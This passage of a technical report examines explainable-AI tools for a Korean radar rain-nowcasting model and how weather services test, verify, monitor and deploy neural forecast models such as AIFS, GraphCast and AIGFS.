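| 1 | 0.824 | 0.604 | 0.480 |
| 2 | 0.710 | 0.419 | 0.419 |
| 3 | 0.642 | 0.326 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.579 | 0.243 | 0.255 |
| 5 | 0.514 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| 6 | 0.462 | 0.126 | 0.168 |

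One hour ahead, the model's critical success index for heavy rain is 0.433, which means about 1.3 misses and false alarms combined for every hit. Six hours ahead it is 0.067, or about 14 for every hit. A forecaster has some reason to rely on the model's heavy-rain forecast one hour ahead and almost none six hours ahead. A good explanation should therefore raise trust in some of the model's forecasts and lower it in others.

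### What the users wanted to know

The researchers held 16 online meetings with the institute and consulted outside experts in person three times. They started from a published bank of questions that people ask about AI systems and reduced the answers to three needs.

Forecasters wanted to know whether the model behaves consistently in different kinds of rain, because a known bias in, say, thunderstorms would help them decide when to use it. They also wanted the reasons for a forecast. Over six hours, rain depends on how storm cells move, grow and die, so they hoped to see which small cells the model predicted would develop and watch those places more closely. Finally, they wanted to know how reliable the forecast was at each location.

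Most of these discussions were with the institute that developed the model, so the list may reflect its researchers' interests as well as those of forecasters on shift. The paper acknowledges that it involved a specific set of users and that others may want something else.

### The model's record in each kind of rain

To meet the first need, the researchers trained a second network to recognise the type of rain in the radar images. They fine-tuned the part of the rain model that condenses its input, using examples from 2020 that the institute had sorted by type. The interface then shows the forecaster how well the rain model has performed on that type of rain. A single chart combines the probability of detection, the share of rain forecasts that were correct, the critical success index, and the bias, which is the number of events forecast divided by the number observed.

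The classifier was right on 93% of its test examples, but most examples came from two categories:

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Monsoon front over central Korea | 280 |
| No rain | 218 |
| Isolated thunderstorm | 53 |
| Low-pressure system, east coast | 43 |
| Monsoon front over southern Korea | 29 |
| Low-pressure system, inland | 24 |

The researchers set aside a fifth of the examples for testing, about 130 in all, with only about six southern monsoon fronts and five inland lows. A classifier that got those eleven wrong and everything else right would still score about 92%, so the overall accuracy is almost no evidence that their classifier recognises the two rarest types. The researchers tried to compensate by showing it rare types more often during training, and they say a working system would need more labelled examples.

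The same shortage affects the scores forecasters see. One hour ahead, the rain model did best in inland lows, the type with the fewest examples. Those 24 radar sequences, all from one year, may represent only a few storms. The model did worst six hours ahead on days labelled as ordinary weather, when it missed much of the rain that fell.

This module provides verification sorted by the kind of weather the forecaster is facing, without explaining the model's internal workings. It resembles what US and Norwegian forecasters asked for when they wanted to know where a model fails.

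### Attribution maps

The researchers used feature attribution to show the reasons behind a forecast. They compared several methods by erasing parts of the radar images, starting with the parts each method scored highest, and measuring how quickly the forecast got worse. Integrated gradients, which compares the input with a baseline, did best. The interface shows this method's scores separately for no rain, light rain and heavy rain, so a forecaster can see which radar echoes counted towards each.

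Outside experts then examined the maps for cases of extreme rain from the summer of 2020. In one, a monsoon storm was moving in from the west, and the highest scores lay along the edge of the radar's range. The experts thought this was an artefact, probably because the storm was coming from an area the radar couldn't see. In another, the map seemed to highlight scattered cells that were dying as they moved against the direction of a cold front. In the third, the map highlighted the area where warm, moist air from the seas on both sides of Korea was rising over the Taebaek mountains.

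The two sensible maps are weak evidence that the model has learned meteorology. The researchers chose cases whose dynamics the experts could recognise, and three cases are too few to tell how often the maps make sense. A radar-only model receives no humidity data, so it can't have used the moist air directly and could only have learned what rain tends to do near those mountains.

The average of 75 maps was more useful, showing that the input that mattered lay within about 150 km of the forecast location, mostly to the west, where most of Korea's weather comes from. The network's design limits each forecast to input from within about 200 km. Rain moving at 60 km an hour covers 150 km in two and a half hours, and rain that will arrive in four hours is still 240 km away, outside the area the model can use. The researchers conclude that the model's forecasts from about three hours ahead may be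 guesses.

The 60 km an hour is an assumed maximum, and rain moving at half that speed would take five hours to cross the same distance. The limited range probably doesn't explain the whole fall in the model's scores, since MetNet's scores also drop steeply. Still, the finding gives developers a reason to widen the area the network uses and an office a reason to hide the later hours of the forecast. Neither change would require anyone on shift to interpret an attribution map.

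### How confident the model should be

The third need was a measure of confidence. For each point, the network produces a raw score $z_k$ for each class and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

An ordinary network uses $T = 1$, and training tends to push its probabilities too close to 0 and 100%. Temperature scaling corrects this after training by choosing a better value of $T$, the temperature. Suppose the raw scores at one point are 0 for no rain, 1 for light rain and 3 for heavy rain. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 4%, 11% and 84%. At a temperature of 2, they are 14%, 23% and 63%. The model's confidence falls, but heavy rain is still the most likely class, so the forecast map doesn't change.

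The researchers used local temperature scaling, in which a small extra network calculates a temperature for each point on the map from the radar images and the raw scores. A single temperature would suit the whole map only if the model were equally overconfident everywhere. They trained a separate network for each lead time, on data that had not been used to train the rain model.

They measured the result with the expected calibration error, or ECE. The calculation sorts forecasts into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the class the model chose, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of its forecasts that were right:

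$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose 1,000 forecasts fall into two bins. The first has 600 forecasts with an average confidence of 95%, and 90% of them are right. The second has 400 forecasts with an average confidence of 70%, and 50% of them are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 11 percentage points on average.

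| Hours ahead | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.099 | 0.055 |
| 3 | 0.170 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.232 | 0.168 |
| 5 | 0.290 | 0.109 |
| 6 | 0.320 | 0.003 |

Before scaling, the model's accuracy fell with lead time more than its confidence did, and six hours ahead its confidence was off by 32 percentage points. Scaling reduced the error at every lead time, but very unevenly. The four-hour forecasts were still off by 17 percentage points, while the six-hour forecasts had a smaller error than the one-hour forecasts. To save computing, the researchers calculated the ECE from ten random samples of 250 points each. With samples that small, chance alone could shift a value by a percentage point or more, so the 0.003 is better read as "small" than as an exact figure.

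A model can also have a low ECE even if its heavy-rain forecasts are poorly calibrated. If the model forecasts heavy rain at 1% of the points and is overconfident there by 50 percentage points, this adds at most 0.005 to the ECE. A forecaster deciding on a flood warning needs the calibration of the heavy-rain forecasts alone, which the paper doesn't report.

Showing only the confidence of the chosen class also hides the probabilities of the other classes. Suppose the calibrated probabilities are 45% for light rain, 30% for heavy rain and 25% for none. The map shows light rain with 45% confidence, but a town that should act at a 10% chance of heavy rain needs to see the 30%.

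### Four forecasters' answers

The researchers built three clickable prototypes. Prototype A showed only the forecast, and Prototype B added the three explanations. Prototype C simplified the attribution display and added weather maps that the rain model doesn't use, so that forecasters could check the model's output against other evidence. The four forecasters rated their trust in each prototype on a five-point scale, then rated whether each explanation was easy to understand, whether they would use it in practice and whether it let them trust the prediction.

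The forecasters trusted B and C more than A. The record by rain type and the confidence display both raised trust to some extent. The forecasters found the attribution maps hard to understand and thought they were unlikely to use them in practice. They were also unlikely to use the confidence display, because they often have to decide quickly and both the maps and the display took effort to interpret. They wanted any such tool connected to the systems they already use.

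The researchers blame the radar-only input for part of the trouble with the attribution maps. Radar shows the rain that results from the physics, so the maps can highlight only the sideways movement of storm cells. A forecaster who has watched the radar for the past hour has already seen that movement. To learn why a cell will grow, a forecaster would look at the moisture and the rising air, but this model has no data on either. The maps had done best in the erasing test, so the forecasters would not necessarily have preferred a more faithful map.

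Jaesik Choi, one of the researchers, discusses the study in *예보 지원을 위한 설명가능 인공지능* (2025), an article on explainable AI for forecasters in the weather service's policy journal. He calls the pilot system "somewhat" effective at raising trust and helping decisions, and reports that trust rose from A to B and again from B to C. He concludes that forecasters need intuitive explanations and a simple interface. In the same issue, Eunchul Chang, an atmospheric scientist at Kongju National University, argues that forecasters can't yet use neural forecasts as they stand because they have trouble judging the structure of the errors, whereas they correct physics-based models for errors they know. By that argument, the record by rain type was the most valuable part of the interface. It was also the only one of the three explanations that the forecasters did not describe as hard to understand or unlikely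 to be used.

Four answers are too few to conclude much more than that. If the forecasters had no preference and chose at random, all four would favour B over A one time in 16. C had both a simpler display and more maps than B, so it's unclear which change raised trust. People may also give higher ratings to a prototype that its developers have visibly worked on.

The abstract says the explanations increased "decision utility" as well as trust, but the researchers recorded no decisions. The forecasters did not issue forecasts with the interface, and nobody compared their judgements with the rain that fell. Higher trust in the model's forecasts of heavy rain six hours ahead would do harm.

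### What the Korean team and weather service did next

The same group then tried a different kind of explanation, which finds similar past storms. Kim and colleagues interviewed users to decide how many past cases and likely causes the tool should show. The tool explains a later version of the rain model, with eight rain classes instead of three. The interface was ready to deploy on the weather service's internal network when they published.

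Their case studies include a confident but wrong explanation. Melting snow reflects radar strongly and can make rain look much heavier than it is, an error that radar specialists call a bright band. The tool attributed such cases to convection, the rising of warm air that causes thunderstorms, with almost 100% certainty. A forecaster could easily have taken that as support for a heavy-rain forecast. Kim and colleagues had too few labelled bright-band cases to teach the tool to recognise them. They suggest that engineers could use such unanimous certainty as a sign that the model may be overestimating the rain. They think the tool was uncertain in drizzle because the model is biased towards heavier rain and represents light rain poorly.

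The researchers did not test whether forecasters made better decisions with the tool, and left operational use to later work. The KAIST XAI (explainable AI) Center lists the weather project among its past projects.

The weather service has moved on to another model. Lee and Cho (2025), in *Incorporating AI/ML into Weather Forecasting*, report that forecasters began a trial of the service's new rain model, NowAlpha, in February 2025. They also report that forecasters told the service they needed similar-case search and interpretable AI, among other things, and that the service's plan for 2025 to 2027 includes interpretable AI. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Excels at Calculations, but Struggles with Physical Interpretation of Weather* (2025) reports that by November 2025 NowAlpha was in full operation and the service was introducing explainable AI to show the basis of its forecasts. Neither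 account describes a trial that compared forecasters' decisions with and without explanations.

Changing the model creates a problem for explanations. The similar-case tool relies on the internal numbers of the older network, and NowAlpha has a different design, so developers would have to train the tool again and forecasters would have to learn what its answers mean for the new model. Lee and Cho show that NowAlpha's forecasts also drifted, with no change to the model, after the service upgraded the quality control of its radar data. The calibration and the scores by rain type describe how the model behaved on the old data, so they would need checking after any such upgrade.

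### Whether explanations improve decisions

Better evidence on decisions comes from outside meteorology. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports an experiment in which people recruited online each made 50 decisions, in one of six conditions, using two real datasets. Seeing an AI prediction made their decisions more accurate, but adding an explanation made no significant difference. The researchers note that without a group who saw only the prediction, they could have wrongly credited the explanations with the improvement. The Korean study included a prediction-only prototype but compared it with the others only on trust.

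*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) is closer to the Korean attribution maps, because it tested images that highlight the parts a model relied on. Participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Seeing the model's prediction made their guesses about two years more accurate on average. It helped people whose own guess was poor, but could hurt when their guess was good and the model's was bad, which is the case that matters most to an experienced forecaster. The highlighted images did not improve accuracy, and the quality of the explanations made little difference to accuracy or trust.

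Neither experiment used forecasters, and expertise could change the result in either direction. Forecasters can check an explanation against a weather balloon or a satellite image, which someone guessing an age from a photograph cannot do. But an explanation that matches their picture of a storm may persuade them more than it should. The evidence gives weather services good reason to doubt that attribution maps will improve warnings, but it isn't conclusive.

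Choi asks for a standard way of evaluating explanations that covers how faithfully they reflect the model, how stable they are under small changes to the input, and how useful they are to real users. Measuring usefulness takes the most work because it needs many forecasters. If forecasters accept half of a model's bad forecasts, and an explanation reduces that to 40%, a study would need about 390 judgements of bad forecasts with explanations and another 390 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four forecasters would have to make nearly 200 of these judgements each, while 56, the number who ranked rain nowcasts at the Met Office, would make about 14 each. They would also have to judge good forecasts.

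## How a neural model is tested before operational use

Nobody has shown that explanations help forecasters reject bad forecasts, so weather services depend mainly on testing to find out where a neural model fails. They have tested physics-based models for decades, and most of their methods also work for neural models. But a neural model learns from the same archive of past weather that the test cases come from, and its developers often train it on the scores that the service will use to judge it. A test that is fair to physics-based models can therefore give a neural model a better result than it deserves.

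### What a test has to rule out

Training on the summer of 2021 fits a network's weights to that summer's weather, so its forecasts for July 2021 are poor evidence of how well it will forecast July 2027. Testers need years that the developers never used, and these are scarce because developers want the newest data for training. ECMWF fine-tuned version 1.1 of AIFS on analyses from January 2016 to January 2023 (Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry, 2026, *Farewell to the external AI models*). For the ensemble version that it introduced in May 2026, ECMWF used analyses from 2018 to 2024, so a test of that version on 2024 would partly reuse its training data.

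Excluding the training years usually leaves only a year or two for testing, with few extremes and perhaps only one kind of winter. A model that did well in a season of Atlantic gales could do worse in one of long easterly cold spells. The same caution applies to physics-based models, as Bröcker and colleagues point out, but weather services have watched those through many winters.

The choice of reference can also favour one model. Suppose a remote valley is at 5°C, and one centre's physics-based model runs a degree too warm there. With no nearby thermometer to correct it, the centre's analysis will give 6°C. Scored against that analysis, the centre's own forecast of 6°C appears perfect, and another centre's correct forecast of 5°C appears a degree too cold. A neural model trained on the first centre's analyses would learn the warm bias and share the unfair advantage.

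The data used to score a forecast can also make a model look worse than it is. In May 2026, ECMWF changed how its physics-based system represents snow on sea ice. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that the new AIFS had Arctic temperature errors up to 30% larger than the old version's when they scored each against its own starting analysis. The increase in error was less evident against observations, and the ensemble version still generally beat the physics-based model there.

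A model trained to minimise squared error has an advantage on RMSE because it blurs its forecasts. The new AIFS blurs less than the old one, and Chantry and colleagues consider its forecasts more useful even though its RMSE is slightly worse. Bröcker and colleagues ask whether it is circular to train and judge a model with the same score, but also whether using different scores would be unfair to neural models. They leave the question open. A service can avoid much of the difficulty by using several scores and checking separately for blurring.

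### The World Meteorological Organization's comparison

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) began its Weather Prediction Model Intercomparison Project, WP-MIP, in late 2024 to compare different kinds of model under the same rules. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues describe a design in which each participating centre makes 122 ten-day forecasts, starting every third day of 2024. Forecasts that start on consecutive days cover much of the same weather, so the gaps make the cases more independent. The organisers chose 2024 to test models on data outside their training period, since many developers had trained on data up to 2022 and fine-tuned on a little more.

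The centres run each model in two streams. In one, the model starts from its own centre's analysis, as it would in daily use, and in the other it starts from ECMWF's. If a model improves with ECMWF's analysis, some of its errors came from its usual starting conditions. To reduce bias towards any one centre, the researchers score every forecast against analyses from Canada, ECMWF, Russia, the UK and the US, and weight the analyses equally.

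Eleven institutions had contributed by July 2026. Their models include ten physics-based, six neural and three hybrid ones. The preliminary results cover temperature about 5.5 km up and the energy of high-altitude winds.

| Kind of model | Temperature errors | Small-scale detail after ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | ECMWF's is the most accurate from its own analysis; the others cluster behind it | About right in most models |
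| Neural | Three with a design based on GraphCast roughly match ECMWF's physics-based model; ECMWF's neural model does better | Too little in all six |
| Hybrid | The Canadian and UK hybrids closely match ECMWF's physics-based model | Close to that of the physics-based model inside each hybrid |

All the physics-based models improved when they started from ECMWF's analysis. The German one became indistinguishable from ECMWF's own model, so its usual disadvantage on this measure comes from the analysis, not the model. The Canadian and US neural models also improved. The German neural model trained only on German data, so it can help show whether the other two gained from a better analysis or just from data similar to what they trained on. If it doesn't improve with ECMWF's analysis, familiar data becomes the likelier explanation, and the researchers would have to run further training experiments.

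The hybrids have the neural models' accuracy on large scales, but also some of their faults. Most of the neural models' forecasts cool steadily over the ten days, and the Canadian hybrid's forecast cools with the neural forecast that steers it. The German neural model doesn't drift in this way, perhaps because its developers used one consistent set of data instead of training on ERA5 and fine-tuning on newer analyses.

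These early results do not cover rain, fog or surface wind, which account for most of the warnings that offices issue. The project also has no ensembles. The next phase has nine themes, including extremes, physical consistency and regional performance. Operational meteorologists will also judge rain forecasts without knowing which model made them.

The project will soon need a new test period because developers are already training on 2024. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out what should replace the present design. Storing forecasts as models make them is one safe option, since nobody can train on weather that hasn't happened.

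### Extreme Weather Bench

A single year contains few disasters, so McGovern and colleagues built Extreme Weather Bench, a set of tests based on severe events around the world between 2020 and 2024. It covers heat waves, major freezes, severe thunderstorm outbreaks, 98 tropical cyclones that reached land, and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that can bring floods). Anyone can download the cases and the code.

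Each category has measures that relate to what people need to know. For a heat wave, these include the errors in the highest temperature and in the temperature of the warmest night, because people who can't cool down overnight are more likely to die. For a cyclone, they include the errors in the place and time of landfall. The benchmark compares forecasts with weather stations, storm reports and official cyclone tracks where it can, and uses ERA5 for atmospheric rivers.

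The benchmark also includes marginal events for heat, cold and thunderstorms, so that it doesn't reward a model that forecasts extreme weather every day. The marginal heat and cold events are periods of at least five days when temperatures across a large region stayed between the 16th and 84th percentiles of their usual range. The marginal thunderstorm events are days in North America with no tornado reports and fewer than ten hail reports.

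McGovern and colleagues tested AIFS, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet v2 against ECMWF's physics-based forecast.

| Hazard | How the neural models compared |
|---|---|
| Heat waves | Good RMSE overall, but results varied by region. In the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, only AIFS beat the physics-based model on peak temperature at every lead time, and none beat it on the warmest night |
| Freezes | All struggled to predict the lowest temperatures many days ahead |
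| Severe thunderstorms | Better overlap with the affected area and fewer false alarms on outbreak days, but too much risk forecast on marginal days |
| Atmospheric rivers | Better overlap in almost all regions; landfall position better in North America but worse in Europe and Australia |
| Tropical cyclones | Landfall pressure mostly better in the Western Hemisphere, wind speed worse in the Eastern; landfall position and timing mixed |

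Every neural model beat the physics-based one on the marginal temperature events. A service that tested the neural models only on ordinary days would have missed their errors on the hottest nights and in the coldest weather, and would have seen no reason to delay using them.

ECMWF's fine-tuning data for AIFS v1.1 include the summer of the Pacific Northwest heatwave. If the benchmark used that version, or another tuned on the same data, AIFS was tested on an event it had already trained on, so its result there should be treated with caution. McGovern and colleagues acknowledge that some newer models train on all of ERA5, but argue that a common set of test years is still worth having. Such a set is useful only if developers agree to leave those years out of training.

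The thunderstorm results are also indirect. Global models are too coarse to produce individual severe storms, so the benchmark calculates an index from how unstable the air is and how much the wind changes with height, and treats areas with a high index as at risk. The record of actual storms comes from reports, which depend on someone being there to see the hail. For Australia, two reports were enough for a day to count, and one of the researchers collected them from news and social media.

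McGovern and colleagues call their measures "impact-based", but these still measure errors in the predicted weather, so a weather service would have to add its own estimates of what those errors cost.

### What verification researchers want

In a 2026 paper that grew out of a June 2024 workshop at the University of Reading, Bröcker and colleagues call for neural models to be evaluated at least as thoroughly as physics-based ones, and arguably more so. If a physics-based model breaks a physical balance that its designers built in, there is a mistake that developers can look for. A neural model has only learned the balance from data, and nothing in its structure guarantees it, so the model may respect the balance in every case that testers try and break it in the next.

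Storm Ciarán brought record low pressure and severe winds to the UK and Europe in November 2023. Neural models generally predicted its track but underestimated its strongest winds. Storms that form in the same way are common in the training data, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the error. It is unknown how the models would handle a storm with more unusual dynamics.

Bröcker and colleagues also worry about who does the testing. Anyone who supplies forecasts has a reason to choose the variables, period and score that suit their model. The researchers therefore want tests that neural models are likely to do badly on, though these are hard to devise in advance. People have usually found errors such as rain over deserts by looking at maps. One proposal is for professional societies to publish independent reports on models, like consumer reports on products. Shared benchmarks would also help,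 although developers can tune their models to them.

They also want explanation methods in the standard tests, partly because they expect EU law to require explainability. That legal argument is weaker than it looks, because they cite an introductory recital of the AI Act, and the Commission's draft guidelines leave ordinary weather forecasting out of the high-risk category.

More than 200 experts met in Montreal in October 2025 to discuss how to evaluate AI forecasts before operational use. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) reports their main conclusion, that verification no longer takes place only after the forecast. Developers now also train models on verification scores, so the choice of score shapes the model. Training on some scores makes forecasts too smooth, and training on others makes them predict too much rain. The participants called for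 transparent scores and practical tools that detect unrealistic output.

After their workshop, the WP-MIP researchers agreed on a common plan that keeps training and test data apart and gives more attention to Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions. The discussions would also help WMO revise its verification standards, according to Environment and Climate Change Canada's workshop page, *Verification of AI-models in Operational Centers* (2025). Nobody knows how well good results in one region carry over to another, and *Forecasting the Future* (Jean, Pappenberger and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the questions that WMO's pilot projects still have to answer.

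### What a forecast office still needs to know

A global score can stay almost the same while forecasts for one region get worse. When Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started GraphCast from the analysis of ECMWF's upgraded system, GraphCast's average bias over the northern hemisphere was much the same as before. But its six-day forecasts became colder over north-eastern Europe and Russia, and their errors there grew. A forecasting office in Estonia would need to know that, and could find out only from a map of the errors or from its own weather stations.

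Offices can also check how a neural model would have forecast similar past cases. These models take so little computing power that researchers can produce forecasts for decades of past weather. *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* (2025) describes an archive of GraphCast forecasts for 1979 to 2024. An office could look up every past storm that sent wind down its valley and see what the model would have forecast. However, the model was trained on data up to 2019, so only the last five of those 46 years are a fair test.

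Suppose a valley has ten dangerous windstorms in five years and the model predicts eight of them. The detection rate is 80%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 97%. If six offices with similar valleys pooled their records and found that the model had predicted 48 of 60 storms, the range would narrow to about 68–89%. In practice it would narrow less, because one storm often hits several valleys.

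Forecasters on shift have no time to search an archive, so they need a short list of known faults. ECMWF published a good example after AIFS began to forecast rain where there was none. The false rain kept appearing at the same places, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia. It was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. A forecaster who has read this can ignore a patch of forecast rain over the Fens when no weather system is nearby, and be more suspicious of the amount when one is.

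### When the model or its input changes

AIFS began forecasting false rain after it went into operation. Slides from ECMWF (2026), which call the problem "rain pox", report that the model initially performed very well after its launch in February 2025. ECMWF then introduced a new version of its physics-based system, which changed the soil moisture in the analysis. AIFS had learned an unphysical link between soil moisture and rain, which nobody had noticed while the soil moisture resembled the training data. ECMWF retrained the model with soil moisture contributing 100 times less.

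ECMWF (2025) announced an emergency fix to soil moisture in its physics-based forecasts on 14 May. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that its neural model, AIFS, had errors 5–15% lower than the physics-based model for most variables several days ahead. These global averages can hide local errors, since an error of a few millimetres in the Fens hardly affects them.

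A year later ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system again, and this time it tested the neural models beforehand. Ben Bouallègue and colleagues started five neural models and the physics-based model from two months of analyses from the new system. The physics-based model improved, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet were roughly unaffected, and GraphCast, Aurora and AIFS v1.1 got worse. Those three had all been fine-tuned, which makes a model more accurate by fitting it closely to one kind of analysis, and so makes it more sensitive to changes in the analysis.

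ECMWF had to replace AIFS on the same day as the physics-based system, 12 May 2026. Chantry and colleagues had five months of trial data from the new physics-based system. Fine-tuning on these data alone failed because the network either overfitted them or learned too little from them. Mixing them with older analyses worked better. The resulting model made better forecasts than the old one when both started from the new analysis, and the researchers expect further gains from trial data that cover more of the year.

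Users were told on the ensemble's implementation page to review only test forecasts from 14 April onwards, which gave them only four weeks before the change. Norwegian forecasters had asked for at least 6 to 12 months of parallel running. A longer trial would have required ECMWF to delay improvements to its physics-based forecasts or to run both versions of the whole system for months.

Hybrid models need retesting too. *Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) compares two hybrids, one with its neural part fine-tuned on data up to 2020 and the other on data up to 2023. The second was up to 10% better, though the researchers couldn't tell whether the gain came from more data or from more recent data. They recommend periodic retraining.

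An unchanged model may also get worse as the climate changes, but the evidence is mixed. *UT-GraphCast Hindcast Dataset* reports that versions of GraphCast trained on data up to 2020 do better in recent years than versions trained on data up to 2017. *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026) found that neither GraphCast nor FourCastNet 3 got significantly worse after its training years. It cites other work in which neural forecasts of winter temperatures over northern land resembled the climate of 15 to 20 years earlier.

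Some researchers want to adapt the model continuously. *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate* (2026) proposes corrections that learn from recent forecast errors, which would avoid retraining the model. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) instead proposes keeping the forecasting model fixed and adjusting the starting conditions to suit it. Continuous correction would make testing harder, because the model in use would no longer be the one that passed the tests. A weather service could limit the problem by capping the size of the corrections and recording each one.

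### How monitoring would catch a decline

A model's error can rise without the model getting worse, because some years are harder to forecast. In northern Norway, GraphCast, FourCastNet 3 and ECMWF's physics-based model all had their largest errors in 2020. The researchers therefore looked at the difference between each neural model's error and the physics-based model's error for the same weather. They also resampled the record in seven-day blocks, because consecutive days are alike and treating them as independent would make the results look more certain than they are.

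How quickly monitoring detects a decline depends on its size. If the daily difference between two models varies by $s$ (its standard deviation) and the average difference shifts by $d$, the shift becomes about twice its standard error after

$$n \approx \left(\frac{2s}{d}\right)^2$$

independent days. Suppose the difference in temperature error varies by 0.3°C from day to day. A sudden loss of 0.3°C would show up in about four days, but a loss of 0.05°C would take about 144, and longer still in practice because the days aren't independent. A service needs other checks for small or local faults.

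One check is to monitor every station separately. Suppose a healthy model forecasts rain on 10% of dry days at a typical station. An alarm set at six false rain forecasts in 15 dry days would flag about 11 of 5,000 healthy stations by chance, while an alarm set at eight would usually flag none. Places like the one in the Fens would exceed even the higher limit if the false rain persisted. Another check is to compare each day's analysis with the range of values in the training data, which might have alerted ECMWF to the unusual soil moisture before the false rain appeared.

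The comparison model can also change. On 12 May 2026 ECMWF replaced both its neural and its physics-based models, so a change in the difference between their scores could have come from either. Scoring a third model from another centre against the same stations would help show how much each replacement contributed.

The US weather agency NOAA already routinely monitors the scores of its neural model AIGFS, a version of GraphCast that it fine-tuned on its own data. A NOAA poster (Shi, 2026) shows the agency's standard verification system applied to AIGFS. Using the same system for neural and physics-based models makes their results comparable. The automatic alarms for unusual input and for single stations are this report's proposals and do not describe what NOAA does.

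### A test sequence

A service that wants to adopt a neural model could order these tests from least to most effort, so that a poor model fails before forecasters spend months on it. "Established" in the table means that at least one major centre or international project already uses the test.

| Step | What the service does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the test years | List all training and fine-tuning years, and use only later ones | Established in WP-MIP |
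| Score the basics | Measure errors and bias against stations and several centres' analyses | Established |
| Check realism | Look for blurring, impossible values, and winds that don't match pressures | Established in research; proposed as a condition for approval |
| Test dangerous weather | Run severe and marginal cases, including the region's own worst storms | Proposed; Extreme Weather Bench supplies cases |
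| Test the region | Score local stations by type of weather, at the probabilities where users act | Station scores established; the rest proposed |
| Ask forecasters | Have them rank unlabelled forecasts before they see the outcome | Proposed; WP-MIP plans unlabelled judgements of rain forecasts |
| Run in parallel | Show the forecasts beside existing guidance, without relying on them | Established; a minimum of 6 to 12 months is the Norwegian forecasters' proposal |
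| Monitor every day | Track scores against another model, with alarms for odd input and single stations | Scores established; alarms proposed |
| Retest after a change | Repeat the tests when the model, the analysis or the observations change | Score comparisons established at ECMWF; repeating the regional and severe-weather tests proposed |

*What is a realistic forecast?* (Ben-Bouallègue, 2026) provides a theory for the realism check. It describes a move from verification to falsification, meaning a search for evidence that a forecast could not be real weather. A model can fail that test on a single map, such as one with negative rainfall, no matter how good its average score is.

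According to *AICON*, Germany's neural model ran in technical operation from September 2025 and became fully operational on 2 March 2026. Forecasters therefore saw it run through an autumn and a winter before then, but not a summer thunderstorm season. ECMWF also shares test forecasts before an upgrade, and *IFS Cycle 50r1 enters the Release Candidate Phase* says they should not be used in operations.

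Parallel running is the hardest step to shorten because it has to cover the seasons in real time. The other tests can use stored forecasts, and a neural model can produce a year of them quickly. When an upgrade to the centre's analysis system leaves only four weeks for parallel running, a service could instead rerun its regional and severe-weather cases from past analyses made with the new system, if the centre supplies enough of them. Five months of analyses would still leave out more than half the year.

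## How weather services have put neural models to work

Weather services that already run neural models shortened this sequence at different steps. ECMWF's archive holds forecasts from its neural model, AIFS, starting in February 2024, a year before the model became operational. NOAA ran demonstration versions of its neural models for about seven months, which covered a hurricane season but not a whole winter. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center got to know one new neural model during the same season they began using it. All three kept their physics-based models running.

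| Date | Body | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2025 | ECMWF | AIFS becomes operational, with a single forecast per run |
| 1 July 2025 | ECMWF | An AIFS ensemble of 51 forecasts joins it |
| 17 December 2025 | NOAA | Three systems become operational: a neural model, a neural ensemble and a mixed ensemble |
| 2 March 2026 | Germany's DWD | AICON becomes fully operational |
| 5 May 2026 | NOAA | A new version of the National Blend of Models |
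| 12 May 2026 | ECMWF | Version 2 of AIFS |
| 27 July 2026 | NOAA | Version 1.1 of its neural model |

### What "operational" meant at ECMWF

AIFS was experimental for some months while ECMWF improved it in consultation with its member states and other users. According to ECMWF (2025), making it operational meant that the model was openly available and had support around the clock. Operational status did not mean that AIFS replaced the physics-based models. Florian Pappenberger, who directs ECMWF's forecasts and services, calls the neural and physics-based models complementary and leaves users to decide which suits them. Each national service still had to decide for itself whether to rely on AIFS.

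ECMWF justified the launch of AIFS mostly with average scores. AIFS beat physics-based models by up to 20% on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, though the physics-based model kept a finer grid, 9 km against 28 km. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan write in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that once the model was in operation, ECMWF could begin to learn from forecasters' feedback how it handled particular events. AIFS had already forecast the Gulf Coast snowfall of January 2025 well, although snow like that falls there only about once in 100 years. The three also acknowledge that the model still struggled with small-scale extremes because it was trained to minimise squared error.

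The developers built some physical limits into the network. Its last layer keeps rain, humidity and runoff from going below zero, holds cloud cover between 0 and 1, and makes snowfall a fraction of total precipitation. This improved the scores for rain and reduced the excess of light rain that earlier versions forecast. The network can still forecast wrong amounts that are physically possible, such as the false rain that later appeared over the English Fens.

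The fallback was the physics-based model, which ECMWF still runs. It protects forecasters if the neural network fails, but not if the analysis is late or wrong, because both models start from the same analysis. ECMWF gave users webinars, blog posts and an explanation sheet, and left the rest of the training to the national services.

### NOAA's three systems

NOAA started from a model that someone else had built. It took GraphCast and fine-tuned it on analyses from its own physics-based system and from ECMWF. The result is the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System, or AIGFS. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, describe it and two ensembles:

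- AIGFS makes a 16-day forecast four times a day, using about 0.3% of the computing that the physics-based GFS needs.
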